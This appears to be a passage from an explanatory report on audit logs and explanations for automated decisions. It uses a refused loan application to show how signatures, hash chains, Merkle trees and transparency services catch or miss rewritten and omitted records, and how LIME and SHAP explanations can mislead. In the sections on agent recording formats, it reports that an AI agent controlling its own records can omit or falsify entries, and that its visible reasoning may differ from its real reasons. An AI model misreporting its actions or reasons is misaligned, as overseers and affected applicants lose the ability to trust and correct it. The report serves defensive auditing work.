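Check 6 also detects a subtler substitution. Suppose the lender's software signed a more generous envelope for another run, and an employee moves it into the file for application 4711. The envelope's signature is genuine, so check 3 succeeds. If the employee also corrects the envelope hash in the header, check 2 succeeds too. But the runtime signature covers the hash of the original envelope together with the log head, so it doesn't match the new combination. Check 6 must use hashes newly calculated from the envelope and the events, not the ones written in the header.

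Where the lender has withheld a payload, check 7 has nothing to recalculate and succeeds automatically.

None of the seven checks compares the events with the permissions in the envelope. If the envelope permits only model 3.2 and the log records a call to model 3.1, the file is still valid, and the regulator has to notice the conflict by reading it. The software also must not reject a file because of its timestamps. The chain fixes the order of the events but not their dates, so the lender could write the entire log in November, put April dates on it and sign it.

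The same key signs the envelope's permissions and its account of what happened, so a valid envelope does not show that anyone independent approved the run. It also does not show that the permissions existed before the run, because the key holder could produce both parts afterwards. A commitment to the permissions published before the run would be better evidence that they existed by then.

### Whose software and whose key?

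If the regulator checked the file with a program the lender supplied, the lender could write one that approved everything. Cardillo therefore requires that the verification software never import the runtime, the software that produces the files. The verification software needs only the rules for canonical JSON, a hash function, a signature check and the published schema. The regulator can run it offline, without installing any part of the lender's system.

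The separation in Cardillo's own code is less complete than this rule suggests. Her verification and runtime packages both depend on a third package for canonical JSON, hashing and signatures. If a bug in that package skipped a field, the runtime could leave the field out of the hash and the verification software would leave it out too, so their hashes would still match. Cardillo also offers a standalone version with fewer dependencies. Because the format is public, a regulator that wanted more independence could commission its own program and compare the results.

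If a forger encloses a public key with his file and the regulator uses that key, all seven checks succeed, even with independent software.

RER files identify the key by its hash, so the regulator knows which key to look for but not whose it is. The format's extended package, the "bundle", can include the public key itself and a check that the key matches a hash elsewhere in the bundle. A forger who makes the whole bundle can make those two match, so the check shows only that the bundle's parts are consistent with each other.

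Cardillo does not specify how the regulator gets the key from elsewhere. The lender could publish its keys in a directory, or a certificate authority could confirm that a key belongs to the lender. The regulator could also store the key the first time it deals with the lender and investigate any later change, but this method works only if the first key was genuine.

Cardillo notes that an operator might publish a key in the directory under a misleading label, and a file would still verify against that key. The directory therefore has to establish who owns each key. Old keys also have to stay available after the lender replaces them, since nobody can check the April file without the April key. If the lender runs the directory, the regulator would be prudent to keep copies of the keys.

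Private keys can also be stolen. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), another Internet-Draft, warns that a thief can forge records indistinguishable from genuine ones. It recommends rejecting everything signed after the date of the theft. But the signer writes the date into the record, so a thief can enter an earlier one. An outside timestamp makes this much harder. Operators can lower the risk of theft by keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device built to resist tampering.

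A dishonest lender can also disown a record by claiming that someone stole its key. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a signer can do this or dispute when the signing took place. A signature alone cannot disprove either claim.

### A false explanation with a valid signature

Cardillo states that a valid file establishes little beyond integrity and possession of the key. Besides mislabelled keys, she lists three limits, each of which can affect application 4711.

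A file can be valid even if the events it records never happened, because the runtime has the signing key and can sign a false log. It can also leave events out before signing. A valid file can also contain an honest mistake. After the failed overnight update, the runtime would have signed the wrong model label.

A file can be valid even if the policy decisions recorded in it are wrong. If a log entry lists a refusal as required by policy 7, the signature protects that entry whether or not the policy requires the refusal. To check the decision, someone would have to apply the policy again to the same inputs.

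A valid file also does not establish that the responses from models and tools are true. Suppose the credit agency confuses the applicant with a woman of the same name and reports three missed payments when she has missed none. The log still records the agency's answer accurately, and the signature shows only that the runtime received it.

The letter to the applicant raises the same problem, as the three-event chain shows. Its last event records reason code 1, low income. Suppose the application was actually rejected because of the missed payments. No one has tampered with the file. The lender's software uses a template that gives low income as the reason whenever an application scores below the pass mark, so it wrote code 1 into event 3, calculated a log head of 30 and signed it a few milliseconds later.

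The true reason would have had code 2. The last record would then have been 702, with these results:

| | Stated reason: income | Stated reason: missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Event 3, joined to the previous hash | 52701 | 52702 |
| Log head | 30 | 31 |
| Signature | 123 | 180 |
| Regulator's check | 123³ mod 187 = 30 | 180³ mod 187 = 31 |

Both versions have valid signatures. The calculation checks whether the signature matches the digits and doesn't use the cause of the refusal. A longer key wouldn't change this, because it makes the lender's signature harder for a stranger to forge but doesn't restrict what the lender can sign.

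The regulator could repeat the check in ten years and get the same result, provided that it still has the public key and nobody has broken the hash function or the signature scheme by then.

Correcting the false explanation also makes the log fail verification. Suppose an employee discovers the mistake in May and changes code 1 to code 2 in the stored file. The log now contains the true reason, but its head is 31 and the signature still yields 30, so the corrected file fails the check that the false original passes. To correct the explanation, the lender would have to sign a second record with the true reason and keep the first one beside it.

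There is still a good argument for signing explanations. Without a signature, the lender could tell the applicant in April that her income was too low, then tell a court in November that it had always blamed the missed payments. The lender would struggle to change its story this way if the regulator or the applicant already held a signed record. If the regulator learns the real reason another way, the signed explanation is strong evidence of what the lender claimed.

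Those other means have to come from outside the file. Cardillo suggests evidence of which runtime was in use, controls on the operator's staff, and comparison with other parties' records. For instance, the credit agency's log could confirm that the agency reported three missed payments, but not how much they counted in the lender's model. Evidence that the lender ran the approved software would not settle the question either if that software contains the faulty template.

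### Recording reasons and reasoning

Two other Internet-Drafts record more about how a decision came about. Both are also works in progress and not IETF standards.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents that also uses canonical JSON and a hash chain. Each record contains the hash of the complete previous record. Signatures are optional in this format, however. If the lender omits the signatures, the employee who altered the income can hide the change by recalculating the later hashes, which requires no private key. Sharif advises operators to store a summary hash of each session in a separate system, which would expose the change.

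The format adds a field showing whether the software wrote a record before, during or after the action, because a log written afterwards can include an entry for a policy check but cannot prove that the check came first. In the August version of the draft, Sharif requires high-risk systems to write a record before any action that changes something outside the system, such as sending a message. The lender's system would have to record its authorisation before it sent the refusal letter.

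The recording software fills in this field itself. A false entry breaks the rules of the format, but the chain of hashes would look the same. An optional timestamp from an outside authority can show that a record existed by a certain time, and the regulator can then compare that time with the date on which the applicant received the letter. (The August version still gives August 2026 as the date for the AI Act's logging duty, which the Omnibus had already postponed.)

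The format also has codes for "deny reasons", but these record why a policy blocked an action by the agent, for example because the agent lacked permission, not why an applicant was refused. Refusing application 4711 would count as a decision of the type "reject", and its outcome could well be "success", because the system completed the action as intended.

The lender can log the policy that governed the decision and a hash of the system's reasoning. For privacy, Sharif excludes the reasoning text from the log, along with the raw inputs and outputs. If the lender later discloses the reasoning, the regulator can check it against the hash logged in April. If the lender kept no copy, the regulator cannot recover the reasoning from the 64-character hash.

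The format from Birkholz and colleagues can record a whole conversation with an AI agent, including messages, tool calls, results and the reasoning trace, which is the text a language model writes before its answer. If a language model had handled application 4711, the regulator could check the trace for any mention of the missed payments. But some companies encrypt these traces, and the regulator then depends on the model's supplier to decrypt them.

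In this format, one signature covers the entire record, and no hashes link one entry to the next. If the check fails, the regulator knows that the record has changed but not where, whereas RER's separate checks narrow down the location. The operator signs after the conversation ends or at fixed checkpoints, and nobody can detect changes made before signing.

The format also puts a short summary outside the signed part. It gives the session number, the agent's supplier, and the start and end times, so a regulator can sort through many files without opening each one. But someone could change the start time in the summary without invalidating the signature, so the regulator should rely only on the times in the signed record.

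Birkholz and colleagues state in the draft that a valid signature does not guarantee that the contents are true, and that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. The format can show that a record is the one somebody signed, but it cannot prove that the record matches what the agent did. In their slides for the 125th IETF meeting, they wrongly promise "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". The format does have a field naming the tool that made the recording, which helps the regulator judge how far to trust the record.

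A reasoning trace may be misleading even if it is recorded perfectly. In the August version of the draft, Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent's visible reasoning may differ from the reasoning that produced its actions. For application 4711, the model could write "the income is too low" in its trace but refuse the loan because of the missed payments. The lender could then sign both the trace and the letter, which would agree with each other but give the wrong reason.

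## Missing, rewritten and withheld records

The seven checks examine only the file the lender hands over. If the lender left out an event or rewrote the file months later, all seven can still pass.

Records are complete for a stated scope if they include every event within it. The scope could be everything the lender's systems and staff did with application 4711 between its arrival and the letter, or every loan decision the lender made in April. The file on 4711 may be complete even if the April log is missing forty other refusals.

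A valid hash chain does not establish completeness, because the lender decides what goes into the file and which version to send.

### Four attacks on application 4711

The simplest attack is to leave out an event before sealing. Suppose the credit agency first reported one missed payment, and model 3.2 returned 16 points, enough for approval under the two-term formula. A minute later the agency reported three missed payments, the score fell to 10 and the system refused the loan. The regulator would want to know why the figure changed, but the lender's software logs only the second result. The chain still has hashes 91, 52 and 30, with a valid signature on 30. The event numbers have no gap either, because the software numbers only the events it logs.

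The lender can also cut off the end of the log. Suppose the software now has a field for the loan officer's review. That afternoon it adds a fourth event, 621 (employee 62, code 1 for "refusal stands"). Joining this to the previous hash gives 30621, which leaves a remainder of 66, and the lender signs 66 as the new log head. In November it sends the regulator the morning's version, which has three events and a valid signature on 30. The log-head check would detect the missing event only if the header contained the later head, but this header also dates from the morning. An employee who had kept a copy of the morning's file could make the same switch without the private key.

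The lender can also rebuild the whole chain. Suppose it decides in November that a lower income would make the refusal look better. It changes the income from 1,900 euros to 1,500, recalculates the score (15 − 9 = 6), enters April dates and signs the result.

| | Record written in April | Hash | Record written in November | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 471119003 | 91 | 471115003 | 68 |
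| Event 2 | 3210 | 52 | 326 | 38 |
| Event 3 | 701 | 30 | 701 | 95 |
| Signature on the last hash | | 123 | | 105 |

The regulator's check succeeds for the November version too, since 105³ mod 187 = 95.

The lender now has two valid chains and can show different ones to different people, which cryptographers call equivocation. It can send the April chain to a court that has seen the applicant's payslips and the November chain to the regulator, which has not. Neither recipient can detect this from its own copy. Kao proves a property named "non-equivocation" for chained evidence, but it means only that nobody can feasibly find two different sequences that end in the same hash. The lender's two chains end in different hashes, so the proof does not rule them out.

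### One root for a million records

The lender can rebuild the chain in November undetected because nobody outside the lender kept the April log head. The lender could send every head to the regulator, but the regulator would then have to store many values. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, reduces them to a single hash.

Suppose the lender decides four applications that day, and their log heads are 12, 58, 30 and 77. It joins neighbouring values, hashes each pair with the toy hash, and repeats this until one value remains:

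```
                61
             /      \
          94          70
         /  \        /  \
       12    58    30    77
      4709  4710  4711  4712
```

The value at the top, 61, is the root. The lender gives it to the regulator the same evening. When the regulator asks for application 4711 in November, the lender sends the file together with an inclusion proof, which consists of the two hashes the regulator needs to get from 30 to the root:

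1. The regulator joins 30 and 77 to make 3077, which hashes to 70.
2. It joins 94 and 70 to make 9470, which hashes to 61.

The result matches the root from April. If the lender sends the rebuilt chain, whose head is 95, the same steps produce 71 and then 62, and the check fails. (Real trees hash records and internal values differently, so that nobody can pass off an internal value such as 70 as a record.)

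Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. Eight records need three hashes, and a million need about 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With a common hash function that produces 32-byte hashes, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

The log keeps growing, so the regulator also needs to know that today's log still contains yesterday's records unchanged. Suppose the lender adds four more decisions the next day, and these form a tree with the root 25. The new overall root is the hash of 6125, which is 14. The lender supplies 25 as a consistency proof, and the regulator joins it to the old root, 61, hashes the result and also gets 14. If the lender had replaced 30 with 95, the left half of the tree would have the root 62 and the new overall root would be 17. With a real hash function, the lender could not find a value that gives 17 when joined to 61 and hashed. When the old tree does not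 fill one half of the new one, the proof needs a few more hashes.

According to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, "verifying a log" can mean either of these checks. Such logs were first used more than a decade ago for Certificate Transparency, a system that puts the certificates that identify websites in public append-only logs. Website owners can search those logs for certificates that someone else obtained for their sites.

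### Timestamps and witnesses

The lender can also send the log head or the root to an outside timestamp authority, which signs it together with the time. A chain rebuilt in November can't get a genuine April timestamp, but a lender could prepare two versions in April, have both timestamped and choose between them later. A timestamp also doesn't reveal records missing from the end of the log. If the afternoon's review disappears, the morning's file on 4711 still has its genuine timestamp.

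Longer intervals between timestamps also leave more time to rewrite records. If the lender submits one root at midnight, it has almost fifteen hours to rewrite a decision made at 9:12. Kao suggests registering high-stakes events one by one with an outside log and batching routine ones, which he reports cuts the cost by a factor of 10 to 100. However, a lender may class a refused loan as routine despite the stakes for the applicant.

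A witness is an independent party that receives each new root, checks that it is consistent with the previous one and countersigns it. If the regulator and the court both require the witness's signature, the lender cannot show them separate histories without the witness's help. The regulator and the court could also compare roots directly, if they know of each other.

### Registration under RFC 9943

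Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, combine signatures, logs and proofs into one architecture, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Unlike the drafts in the previous section, their document is a published IETF standard, RFC 9943. They wrote it with software suppliers in mind, but its messages can carry any signed statement. A transparency service, which ideally has no ties to the lender, keeps the log. Application 4711 would go through these steps:

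1. The lender signs a statement. The header names the issuer (the lender) and the subject (application 4711). The content can be the whole file or just its hash.
2. The service checks the signature against the keys and certificates it trusts, and makes sure the header is complete.
3. The service applies its registration policy, which sets any further conditions for entry.
4. The service adds the statement to its log.
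5. The service returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log includes the statement.

The regulator can verify the receipt offline with the service's public key. The registration policy may be as lax as "accept everything from a known customer", but the service must record the policy in its own log and let auditors repeat the checks. It therefore can't later claim to have applied a stricter policy.

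The subject field can help a regulator find a missing later version. If the lender registered both the morning and afternoon versions under the subject 4711, a regulator with access to the log can list them and ask for the later one. But issuers choose their own subjects, so the lender might have registered the afternoon version under a different one.

The table assumes that the lender controls its key and wants to deceive the regulator.

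| Protection | Event omitted before sealing | End cut off | Chain rebuilt in November | Different chains shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's own chain and signature | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Outside timestamp from April | Not detected | Detected only if the regulator learns of a later timestamp | Detected | Not detected if both chains date from April |
| Inclusion proof against a root kept since April | Not detected | Not detected if the log also includes the shorter version | Detected | Detected only if recipients use the same root |
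| Consistency proofs and an honest witness | Not detected | Detected if the regulator can find every entry on 4711 | Detected | Detected if recipients can find every entry on 4711 |
| Registration under RFC 9943 with a monitored service | Not detected | Detected if the lender registered the later version under the same subject | Detected | Detected if recipients can list all entries on 4711 |

The column for omitted events has the same entry in every row because these techniques protect only what the lender submits. In the original version of the loan case, the software had no field for the loan officer's review. The event numbers had no gap, every hash matched, and neither the timestamp authority nor the transparency service received anything about her. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can refuse to register statements or submit only some of them. They advise recipients to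 reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a service the recipient trusts.

Logging works well for website certificates because major browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging, so a certificate hidden from the logs is nearly useless. A loan refusal takes effect whether or not anyone logs it, and the applicant cannot reject it for lack of such evidence. A law could make unlogged refusals invalid, but the AI Act does not.

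Doğru (2026) argues in *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* that detecting records that were never created requires a second account of the activity from another party. For the loan officer's review, that account might be the building's door log or the computer system's record of who opened the file.

### Who keeps an AI agent's records?

The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists 39 documents related to RFC 9943, many of them proposals for recording what AI agents do. Two of these proposals, both individual drafts rather than standards, differ on who should keep the evidence.

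*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) leaves record-keeping to the operator, in this example the lender. The lender signs a record of each action (the paper calls it a "receipt"), chains the records and presents them itself. Registration with a transparency service is optional. Verification software must reject a chain that doesn't begin with record 0, so the lender can't present only a favourable section from the middle. But the lender decides what each chain covers. If it started a new chain for each application, it could discard the whole chain for application 4711 without leaving a gap in any other.

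To detect whether records are missing from the end of the chain, the regulator needs a checkpoint, a signed note of the chain's last number and hash at some moment. The software must report whether it could check for missing records at the end, and without a usable checkpoint it must not report that nothing is missing. Toraman concedes that a lender can withhold both the end of the chain and the checkpoint that would expose the gap, and that the remaining records would not reveal it.

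In the June version of the draft, Toraman claimed that registration would rule out equivocation, in which a service presents different views of its log to different people. Toraman withdrew this claim in the August version, because a receipt proves only that a record is in the view the service presented. Ruling out equivocation requires consistency proofs and someone to monitor the log, and the draft provides for neither. Toraman also notes that nobody has published a reproducible demonstration of registering these records with an outside service.

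*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) assigns the evidence to an independent custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. The April version requires exactly one record for each important action and lists credit decisions among these actions. The lender signs the record and sends it to the custodian, who checks its number and its link to the previous record before admitting it. The custodian must also reject any record that the lender captured more than 300 seconds before submitting it. The lender therefore could not submit a record in November with an April capture time. It could still claim that the decision dated from April, but the regulator could see the late capture time.

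This arrangement protects much better against later rewriting, because the lender no longer holds the only copy, but the records can still be incomplete. Emirdag argues that a gap in the numbers would reveal suppression, even if someone had compromised the recording software. That is true if the software numbered a record and then lost it. But if the software never recorded a decision, the next one it records gets the number the missing one would have had, leaving no gap.

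The custodian's record contains only hashes of the inputs and the output, with optional summaries, so the lender must still keep the originals. Emirdag notes that the guarantees are void if the lender and the custodian are the same organisation. If they collude, they can invent or suppress records. An applicant who holds a receipt from a second, unconnected service would be harder to deceive.

### Before or after the record is safe

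An honest lender can lose records too. Suppose its server refuses an application and triggers the refusal letter from another system, but holds the log entry in memory to write to disk a moment later. If the power fails before then, the applicant still gets her letter, but the lender loses the log entry.

A system that answers before storing anything is fast but may lose the record in a crash, while waiting for the disk slows every decision. Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, lets the operator choose between the two and shows the choice in a signed receipt. In buffered mode, the receipt marks the record as not yet durable. In the two synchronised modes, the system waits for the computer to confirm that the record is in permanent storage before returning a receipt marked durable.

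For each request, the prototype applies the policy, assigns the next number, writes the record, synchronises it if the operator has chosen to, and signs the receipt, in that order. It numbers and writes only one record at a time, so a later record cannot be written before an earlier one. If writing fails, the prototype stops instead of skipping a number. If a client repeats an identical request, the prototype returns the original decision and does not add a second record to the log. After a restart, it discards an unfinished last record but will not open a log in which a complete record has changed or a number is missing. It can later collect the records into Merkle trees, each with a signed root linked to the previous one.

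Beshane measured the cost on a computer with an Apple M4 Pro processor, using four parallel workers and requests of 2,048 bytes:

| Mode | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check without a record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered record | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Synchronised, data only | 16.02 ms | 240 |
| Synchronised, data and file details | 16.01 ms | 244 |

Waiting for the disk reduced throughput from about 27,000 requests a second to about 242. Adding workers didn't help, because they had to queue for the same log. Throughput stayed near 243 requests a second with one, four or eight workers, while the median delay rose from 4 to 16 to 32 milliseconds. Merkle trees added little time by comparison, since building and signing one for 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds.

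The slower modes seem fast enough for a consumer lender. At 242 a second, one machine could handle more than 870,000 applications an hour, and no applicant would notice a delay of 16 milliseconds. A company that screens thousands of card payments a second would need several logs or would have to accept the risk of buffering. These figures come from a single machine running one simple text-matching policy, without a network or an AI model, so a real system could perform quite differently.

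Beshane's newer claims about RuntimeGuard-AI are still more credible than the ones they replace. An earlier paper described a system that produced zero-knowledge proofs in the background. Such a proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Beshane now reports that the released prototype did not reproduce that paper's performance claims and that its proof component was a dummy. He calls the mismatch a design failure and has removed the component. He also rejects the idea that asynchronous audit records add no overhead.

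Synchronisation protects the record from a power cut but not from the lender, who could restore an older copy of the whole log. The receipt is more useful against that if someone other than the lender holds it, because the holder can demand the matching record and a proof that the log includes it. If the lender enclosed the receipt for 4711 with its letter and later deleted the decision, the applicant could still show that the record had existed.

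### Redaction and guessable values

Sometimes the lender has good reason to withhold part of a record. A regulator checking whether 4711 is in the log doesn't need the applicant's income, and neither does the custodian. The usual solution is to remove the value and keep its hash. The rest of the file remains verifiable, and if the lender discloses the value later, anyone can check it against the hash. Unlike with a missing event, the regulator can see that a value was withheld and ask for it.

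Selective redaction can still mislead. Suppose the lender discloses the income of 1,900 euros but withholds the number of missed payments. The hashes match, and the letter's explanation looks convincing when only the income is visible. Doğru proposes a signed list of which kinds of data a system masked, how it masked them and how many values were affected, which would at least alert the regulator. Doğru acknowledges that the list is only the signer's assertion that the masking took place.

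In Emirdag's format, every record of a credit decision must have at least one redaction entry, which contains a plain hash of the original value. Emirdag presents this as a way to keep raw personal data out of the signed records. It may work reasonably well for a name combined with a long account number. It fails for an income or a number of missed payments, because anyone can hash the possible values until one matches. A competitor could discover a minimum income the same way if it were hashed without a random number.

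Toraman's June version allows a keyed hash for such values. Nobody can compute the hash without a secret key, so outsiders cannot use it to guess the value. But if the lender used one key for every field of every application, all applicants with three missed payments would have the same hash for that field. A regulator who received the key to check one field could also guess the values of all the others.

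A salted commitment for each field avoids both problems. It works like the commitment to policy 7, with a new random number (the salt) for every value. If the lender discloses the income and its salt, the regulator can verify that field but learns nothing about the missed payments, because the lender has kept their salt secret.

### Erasing data from a log that cannot forget

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. Exceptions include data the company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. An append-only log, by design, prevents anyone from deleting entries. Emirdag forbids the custodian to remove admitted records and leaves erasure outside the scope of the draft.

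The lender can reduce the conflict by keeping personal data out of the log, which stores only salted commitments. The values and salts stay in an ordinary database. To erase the applicant's data, the lender deletes both, along with any backups. The chain and the Merkle tree remain valid because they were built from the hashes, and nobody can test a guess against the remaining hashes without the salt. With plain hashes, deleting the database would achieve little, since anyone could still work out by testing guesses that she had missed three payments.

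The salt alone does not settle whether the remaining hash still legally counts as personal data. An entry that lists "application 4711" as its subject and gives an exact time might point to the applicant even if its content is unreadable. Birkholz and colleagues warn issuers to review personal information before registering it. Replacing the application number with a random identifier would be a sensible precaution.

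Erasing the values and salts also destroys evidence. The regulator can still confirm that a record existed in April but not what was in it, and a lender with something to hide could present the deletion as good data protection. The lender could give the applicant her own copy of the values and salts with the letter, so that she could prove the sealed record contained three missed payments even after the lender had deleted its copy.

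## Plausible and faithful explanations

Suppose the regulator now has a complete file on application 4711, with receipts from April that rule out any later change. The regulator still has to find out whether low income, the reason given in the letter, is the correct one. Reading the letter closely won't help much, because low income is a believable reason for refusing a loan whether or not it was the reason in this case.

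*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. The paper is about language-processing systems, but it includes an example from the courts. A judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with convincing reasons, and wrongly believes that the model relied on those reasons.

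Faithfulness also differs from three other properties:

- Accuracy concerns the prediction, here whether the applicant would really have failed to repay. A faithful explanation can describe a bad model.
- Stability means that a method gives the same explanation when someone runs it again, or a similar one for a similar applicant. A program that wrote "low income" on every refusal would be perfectly stable.
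- Usefulness means that the explanation helps someone with a task. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

The regulator therefore can't establish faithfulness by asking experienced loan officers whether the letter makes sense. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement of an explanation's quality from tests of faithfulness, because that judgement measures plausibility.

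### LIME and Shapley values

Two methods have become standard for attributing a decision to input features such as income. Both work by running the model on chosen inputs and don't require access to its internals.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which imitates the model near a single case with a much simpler one, called a surrogate. LIME alters the application many times, runs the model on each altered version, and fits a simple function to the results, usually a weighted sum of the features. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a study of credit-risk models, write this as:

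g* = the g that minimises Σ_z π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

π_x(z) = exp(−‖z − x‖² / σ²)

Here f is the model, x is the application, z is an altered version of x, and g is a candidate surrogate. Ω(g) penalizes complexity in the surrogate. The weight π_x(z) is larger for versions closer to x, and σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. The coefficients of the chosen surrogate, g*, are the explanation.

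Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them for a method named SHAP, in which the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the others have substitute values, for instance those of a typical applicant (the baseline). With n features, feature i receives:

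φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i takes the applicant's value, and the first bracket averages this change over all the orders in which the features could be added. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit has a certain set of desirable properties, including that the values add up to the difference between the applicant's result and the baseline.

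This uniqueness is of limited help because someone still has to choose the substitute values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different versions of the method give very different attributions, which they say makes the uniqueness result meaningless. Some versions give credit to a feature that the model never uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that this can happen when the substitute values depend on the known ones, because correlated features then share the credit.

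The choice of baseline changes which feature ranks first in the lender's two-term formula. For a weighted sum, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the baseline, so the values have the same size as the shortfalls that US lenders may use to choose their principal reasons. Income ranks first when the baseline is the average of all applicants, and missed payments rank first when the baseline is those who only just passed.

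### Two reasons, each sufficient

Now suppose the lender uses a different rule: it refuses anyone who earns less than 2,000 euros a month, and anyone with more than one missed payment. Application 4711 fails on both counts. The baseline is an applicant with 2,600 euros and one missed payment, whom the lender approves. Counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, the model gives these results:

| Values taken from application 4711 | Income | Missed payments | Result |
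|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,600 | 1 | 0 (approved) |
| Income only | 1,900 | 1 | 1 (refused) |
| Missed payments only | 2,600 | 3 | 1 (refused) |
| Both | 1,900 | 3 | 1 (refused) |

Income can be added first, when it changes the result from 0 to 1, or second, when it changes nothing:

φ(income) = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ½

The calculation for missed payments is the same, so each feature has a Shapley value of one half. But correcting either one alone would not have got the applicant the loan. With 2,600 euros and three missed payments she is in the third row, and with 1,900 euros and one missed payment she is in the second. The lender refuses her in both. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) shows more generally that a feature with a large importance weight may not affect the decision.

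LIME can be applied to the same four rows without its complexity penalty, with each feature coded 1 for the applicant's value and 0 for the baseline's. If a version with one change has weight w and one with two changes has weight w², the best-fitting surrogate gives each feature a coefficient of w / (1 + w). This is one half when w = 1, the same as the Shapley value, one fifth when w = ¼, and one tenth when w = ⅑. The lender can therefore make both features look less important by choosing a smaller σ, which lowers w, without changing the model.

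A letter that says only "your income was too low" is true under this rule, because her income was below the limit and that alone was enough for a refusal. The letter is also misleading, because she may find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again. The regulator can expose the omission with a counterfactual test, running the model on her application with an income of 2,600 euros and the missed payments unchanged. The result is still a refusal, so low income cannot be the whole explanation.

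### How to test for faithfulness, and where the tests fail

Removal tests delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes. A second version keeps only those features and checks whether the decision stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests rely on the assumption that each feature contributes independently of the others, which is false for the two-cause rule. Replacing only the income with the baseline value leaves the refusal in place, so income seems irrelevant. Replacing only the missed payments has the same result, so they seem irrelevant too. The second version wrongly accepts the misleading letter, because income alone produces a refusal.

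Removing a feature also requires a substitute value, and mixing values from different people can produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model's behaviour on such inputs may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones. Researchers can instead retrain the model without the feature, but Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people who need explanations often have no access to the model.

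Counterfactual tests avoid the assumption of independence, but they cover only the inputs someone tries. They can also miss a cause that acts through another feature. Pratama and Tseng trained a combination of five models on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. A record of past default, a leading predictor in a simple model, ranked 16th of 17 features in the combined one. They attribute this to the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflects the applicant's credit history. If a regulator deleted the past default but left the grade unchanged, the score might hardly change, even though the default had lowered the grade. Pratama and Tseng conclude that a refusal notice that omits past defaults could describe the model accurately and still be misleading about the decision.

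A natural test for LIME is how closely the surrogate agrees with the model on nearby cases. In the four-row example with w = ¼, the surrogate scores the original application 1.04, each version with one change 0.84 and the baseline 0.64. If any score above 0.5 counts as a refusal, the surrogate agrees with the model on three rows, which carry 96% of the total weight. It is wrong only on the baseline, which the model approves, and that approval is the result the applicant most wants to understand.

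Two models can also agree for different reasons. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared SHAP explanations across 24 datasets for pairs of models that made the same predictions. In 35.4% of comparisons, the models' feature rankings differed substantially, with a rank correlation below 0.5. Disagreement was greatest between different types of model, such as decision trees and linear formulas. This single-author preprint compares yes-or-no predictions. Models that agree on those may still calculate quite different scores, so some of the differences in their explanations may reflect real differences between the models. In that case, a surrogate that matches the lender's decisions is weak evidence of the lender's reasons.

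Stability tests assume that similar decisions about similar people should have similar explanations. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on US census data and then, without changing the model, replaced each person's exact age with a representative age for their group. No grouping changed the prediction for more than 5.8% of the 120 people studied, but between 45% and 94%, depending on the grouping, had a large change in SHAP's value for age without any change in prediction. When Patel reran both methods on unchanged data, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. LIME's measure of agreement with the model stayed almost constant even when its attributions changed.

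These results do not prove that SHAP was unfaithful. As Patel stresses, the model received different ages, so a faithful method could have reported a change. The ranking of the features also barely changed. A regulator who reruns an explanation and gets a different answer has good reason to ask for the settings, but hasn't yet shown that the lender said anything false.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will pass every test. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and must be wrong for some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models or groups of similar inputs. For application 4711, the regulator would learn much more from knowing how often the lender's method is right about refused applicants like her than from a general assurance that the lender uses SHAP.

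### When explanation methods disagree

In an early study, Krishna and colleagues measured how often explanation methods contradict each other. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements in their work, and compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset covered criminal defendants and had only seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement tended to be stronger on the German credit dataset, which has 20 features.

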